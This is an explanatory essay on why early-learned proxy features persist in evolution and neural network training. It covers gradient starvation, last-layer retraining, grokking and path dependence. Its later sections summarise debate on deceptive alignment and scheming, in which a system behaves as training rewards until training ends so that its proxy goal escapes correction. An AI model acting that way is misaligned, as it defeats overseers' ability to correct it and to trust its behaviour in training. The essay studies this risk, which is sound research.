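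Three of the five mutations don't increase resistance on their own, so 72 of the 120 possible orders fail at the first step. One of the three, M182T, has little effect on the original enzyme or slightly weakens it, but it raises resistance about 23-fold once another mutation, G238S, is present. This is because G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying cefotaxime but less stable, and M182T restores the stability.

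The 18 accessible orders are far from equally likely. If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to fix, as in the mutational landscape model, two of the orders account for half of all cases.

None of these early steps traps the population, however, because every combination except the best has at least one neighbour with higher resistance. The landscape therefore has a single peak. Sign epistasis limits the routes to that peak, but the population can still reach it from any combination.

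A landscape can have several peaks only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis, in which each of two mutations determines whether the other helps. In the earlier example, two mutations each added 0.8 to a trait that was 1 unit short of its optimum, so either one helped alone but made the other harmful. According to the review by Srivastava and colleagues, a landscape with n peaks must contain at least n − 1 such interactions, but a landscape can contain many of them and still have only one peak.

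Different kinds of walk can end on different peaks. Suppose a population has a fitness of 1.0. Mutation A raises it to 1.2, mutation B raises it to 1.1, and the two together leave it at 1.0. A greedy walk always takes A, and a random walk takes A half the time. Under natural selection the odds are two to one in favour of A. Whichever mutation fixes first, the other can no longer spread. If a third mutation, C, raises fitness to 1.5 but only alongside B, the greedy walk still stops at 1.2, while half of the random walks reach 1.5.

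On very rugged landscapes, a population's early steps strongly affect which peak it climbs, because it usually starts within reach of many. Srivastava and colleagues report that, for long DNA-like sequences with random fitnesses, an average peak can be reached by uphill paths from about 53 percent of all sequences.

Small populations can also leave a peak by chance, because harmful mutations sometimes fix in them. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* (Servajean and Bitbol, 2022) examined simple landscapes with three sites and more than one peak. The average height of the first peak reached rose steadily with population size in only about 40 percent of these landscapes. In about 30 percent, it was highest at an intermediate population size.

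Some mutations become harder to reverse as others accumulate. *Predominance of positive epistasis among drug resistance-associated mutations in HIV-1 protease* examined 13 mutations that help HIV resist drugs. All 13 reduced fitness in the original virus, but each did less harm once others had fixed. This closed some routes back to the original virus, because removing one mutation at a time would have lowered fitness along the way.

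*Experimental and In Silico Analysis of TEM β-Lactamase Adaptive Evolution* collected 487 observed evolutionary paths of beta-lactamase. Mutations that gave the enzyme a new function were especially likely to show sign epistasis, including reciprocal sign epistasis. So a mutation that adds a function also tends to change which later mutations will help.

### A flat valley instead of a barrier

Something like sign epistasis appears in the two-feature network when the proxy always matches the target. The loss then depends only on the sum of the proxy's contribution P and the target's contribution T, and is zero when P + T = 1. If P is already 1, raising T alone increases the loss.

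But gradient descent can change both contributions at once. If P falls as T rises, the loss stays at zero all the way from the proxy-seeking solution to the target-seeking one, so no barrier separates them. The network stays at the proxy-seeking solution because the gradient along this path is zero.

If the proxy fails in 1 percent of examples, relying on it alone gives a loss of 0.02, while relying on the target alone gives zero. Gradient descent then moves slowly towards the target.

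A target that is learned first can also stay, for the same reason. Suppose developers train the network on data without the proxy until T reaches 1, then switch to data in which the proxy always agrees with the target. The error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and the proxy never grows.

### How an early feature starves a later one

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, or its extension to many classes, instead of squared error. For an example with label y (+1 or −1) and network output f, the logistic loss is

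ln(1 + e^(−yf)).

The product yf is large when the network is confidently right. Each example pushes the weights with a strength of

1/(1 + e^(yf)),

which is 0.5 when yf is 0, about 0.12 when it is 2 and about 0.018 when it is 4. An example that the network already classifies confidently therefore teaches it very little, whichever feature made it confident.

Take the two-feature network again, with a proxy that never errs and scales of 1 for the proxy and 0.3 for the target. Under the logistic loss,

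dP/dt = 1/(1 + e^(P + T))

dT/dt = 0.09/(1 + e^(P + T)).

By time 100, the proxy's contribution P is about 4.3 and the target's contribution T is about 0.38. Without the proxy, T would have reached about 2.1. Training a hundred times longer only doubles each contribution, so the proxy remains 11 times as strong as the target.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in a setting where frequent features slowed the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proved a version for two features whose learning is coupled, in a network wide enough to behave as a linear function of its parameters. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. Their loss function penalizes large parameters, so training has a definite end point and the reduction is permanent.

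Examples where the proxy fails limit the starvation of the target. If the proxy is right in a share p of examples, it stops growing at P = ln(p/(1 − p)) while the target is still weak. For p = 0.99, this is 4.6, and the push on the target has by then fallen to about 4 percent of its initial strength, the same reduction that Qiu and colleagues found. Half of the remaining push comes from the 1 percent of examples where the proxy fails, so the target keeps growing, but slowly.

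To illustrate the problem, Pezeshki and colleagues imagine a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every move right, so nothing further in training leads it to learn chess.

In one of their experiments, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved clusters of points. After the points were shifted slightly, a straight line could separate the clusters, and the network relied almost entirely on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not change this.

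Spectral decoupling is a remedy that penalises large outputs instead of large parameters, so that the network never becomes too confident to learn. In an experiment with coloured digits, colour usually matched the label in training but only 10 percent of the time in the test. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for a network trained on grey digits. The proxy remained, since networks trained with and without the penalty both still followed colour when given colour alone. But the network trained with the penalty was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could override it.

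These figures need some caution. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75 percent of them, and colour predicted the labels better than shape did in training. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test data to choose their settings, and the settings for the methods they compared against were chosen the same way.

### Target features that a network has but barely uses

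Starvation might keep a network from learning a useful representation of the target, or the network might learn a good representation that has little influence on its predictions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that the second is common.

In one experiment, image networks learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which the background matched the bird 95 percent of the time. On the combination of bird and background that the network handled worst, accuracy was 73.8 percent with ordinary test pictures but 93.7 percent when the birds stood against plain grey. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched background in training reached 94 percent on this measure with grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4 percent on the ordinary pictures.

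The networks had evidently kept good bird features. To make them rely on these features, the researchers replaced each network's last layer with one trained on a small dataset in which every group was equally common. They left the other layers unchanged.

| Task | Proxy | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
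| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Groups of people mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell in all four tasks, from 98.1 to 94.2 percent for the birds, because the proxy had been useful on typical pictures.

All four networks had been pretrained, so they may have learned the target features before they encountered the proxy. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks on stacked pictures like those of Murali and colleagues, with an easy digit on top as the proxy and a harder target below. When the proxy never failed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0 percent, because the networks followed the proxy even when it was wrong. For two of the three kinds of lower picture, a simple classifier could still identify the target from the networks' internal activity with high accuracy. It did much worse for photographs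 of cars and trucks, where the gap in difficulty between proxy and target was largest.

So a network can keep acting on a proxy even when the target is already available inside it. A little retraining may then be enough to displace the proxy, but it requires examples in which the proxy and the target differ. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy for the worst group but remained susceptible to misleading correlations.

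### Grokking and the replacement of early solutions

Networks sometimes replace an early solution without any new data. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples but fails on new ones. It then seems to learn nothing useful for a long time before it starts answering new examples correctly too. Researchers first saw this in modular addition, the clock-face task that Kunin and colleagues also used.

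By then the network has little training error left, so something else has to drive the change, such as a penalty on large parameters, which favours the accurate solution with the smallest parameters. For example, memorising every sum on a clock face with 20 positions means storing 400 answers, while a general method can compute them by combining a few waves.

The same penalty can preserve a proxy. In the two-feature network, producing the right output requires a weight of 1 on the proxy alone or 3.3 on the target alone. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is 11 times as large for the solution that uses the target. Grokking is good evidence that an early solution can disappear after training error has almost vanished, but the solution that replaces it is the one with the smaller penalty, which need not be the one that uses the target.

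*Same features, different encodings* tested whether how a network learns a task affects what it has learned by the end of training. It trained networks to do modular addition, recognise handwritten digits, and classify the phases of a simple model of magnetism, learning each task both by grokking and by steady improvement. The two routes produced the same features but encoded them differently.

Two networks that behave identically can also differ much more than this inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. One network that drew a skull came from Picbreeder, an evolutionary search without a fixed goal. The researchers used gradient descent to train another network to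 draw the same skull.

The two networks can also be compared by drawing each hidden unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, the representation of each part of the image was fairly unified and separate from the others. The trained network scattered related information over several units, and unrelated parts affected one another.

Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary methods to produce similar disorder when they optimise for one fixed objective, so this doesn't show that evolution itself produces tidier networks. By a behavioural definition, neither network is more target-seeking than the other. But changing their weights affects the picture differently, so their training history could still matter if training resumes.

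### High and low path dependence

AI safety researchers mostly discuss persistence as "path dependence". The 2022 post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two extremes. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can alter how the final model behaves in new situations, and the mechanisms that form early remain in use, so you can learn a lot about the finished model from tests halfway through training. When path dependence is low, similar training runs all reach much the same result and later mechanisms often replace earlier ones, so a reassuring test halfway through would be weak evidence about the finished model.

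*How likely is deceptive alignment?* finds evidence for both high and low path dependence, and leans slightly towards low. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised very differently, which suggests high path dependence, while grokking suggests low path dependence.

The contrast combines two separate questions, whether runs resemble one another and whether early learning lasts. If the proxy is never wrong, runs of the two-feature network that start from very small weights are almost identical, and all of them end up about 92 percent reliant on the proxy. Yet a brief period of training without the proxy would have changed the outcome completely. Consistent results across ordinary runs are therefore weak evidence that early intervention would make no difference.

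### Could a proxy survive by making a system behave well?

Deceptive alignment would protect a proxy from further training. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes how it could arise in a system that has learned to collect gold coins, when coins are only a proxy. As the system's model of the world improves, it learns how training works. Gradient descent then extends its goal from coins in the current episode to coins at any time, which gives the system a reason to behave as training rewards until training ends. Its reward no longer depends on its goal, so training stops correcting the goal.

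Some researchers think this is very unlikely, and one estimate puts the chance below 1 percent for transformative AI. They extend the earlier argument from pretraining, reasoning that if a model understands the target before it has any long-term goals, fine-tuning on fairly short tasks can correct a proxy long before the model could plan to protect it.

They also doubt that gradient descent would produce long-term goals by accident. A slightly longer horizon reduces immediate reward but isn't long enough to make deception worthwhile. Like the earlier pair of parameters that needed each other, a long-term goal and an understanding of training are useful for deception only in combination, and a large enough loss of reward can stop both from growing.

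Critics ask how well a model must understand the target, since it might form its goals while its concept of honesty is still crude and keep the crude version as its goal after learning a better one. Defenders reply that such a model can't tell its own goal from the target, so it has nothing to hide, and that training would refine the concept and the goal together. That reply depends on the goal continuing to follow the concept as the concept improves. Critics also raise the earlier objection that the goal that earns the most reward may be to get a high score.

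*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes proxy goals that arise before a system knows it is in training from those that arise later. Developers can still train away an early proxy goal by adding examples that penalise it. A long-term goal that arises later might lead the system to cooperate strategically with training straight away. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks the emergence of ambitious long-term goals is one of the weaker steps in the argument.

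Carlsmith also sees several obstacles to removing proxies in time. Developers may not think of every proxy, and they may not know when the system becomes aware of its situation. A pretrained model may already be close to that point when fine-tuning begins.

Both sides accept that a system could understand the target before it has long-term goals, but they disagree about what gradient descent would do next. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* treats extending a proxy's time horizon as a small change, and making the system pursue exactly the right target as a long series of corrections with shrinking benefits. According to the argument from pretraining, making the system pursue the target is the smaller change, because the system already has the concept of the target and long-term goals are hard to train.

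Carlsmith sees some merit in both views. So many long-term goals could motivate deception that one of them is probably close to whatever goal the system has. But earlier training has also brought the system close to the target. A system that collects round gold objects may need only a small correction to collect gold coins. Gradient descent also requires each small change to improve the reward, and it is unclear whether partly extending a goal's time horizon would do so. Carlsmith notes that the order in which goals are learned might not matter if training strongly favours one kind of system and can always reach it.

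### When a proxy persists

In the simplest case, the proxy never fails in the training data, as when the cheese was always in the corner. More training on the same kind of data does not help replace the proxy, because every example rewards the proxy and the intended solution equally.

A proxy can also persist when the data contains exceptions to it, if the network learns to handle those exceptions without giving up the proxy. A network may memorise them, as those in the shortcut experiments by Shah and colleagues probably did. Training on the exceptions then no longer weakens the proxy, so the proxy can grow further and remove most of the remaining error on ordinary examples. Deceptive alignment would have a similar effect, since a system that behaves correctly on every training example leaves no error to correct.

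Otherwise the outcome depends on when training stops. In the two-feature network with squared error, a proxy that is right 99.9 percent of the time keeps control of the network until about time 1,840. The loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.002 long before then. A developer who stopped training once the loss had fallen that far would have a proxy-seeking network, although more training on the same data would have made it target-seeking.
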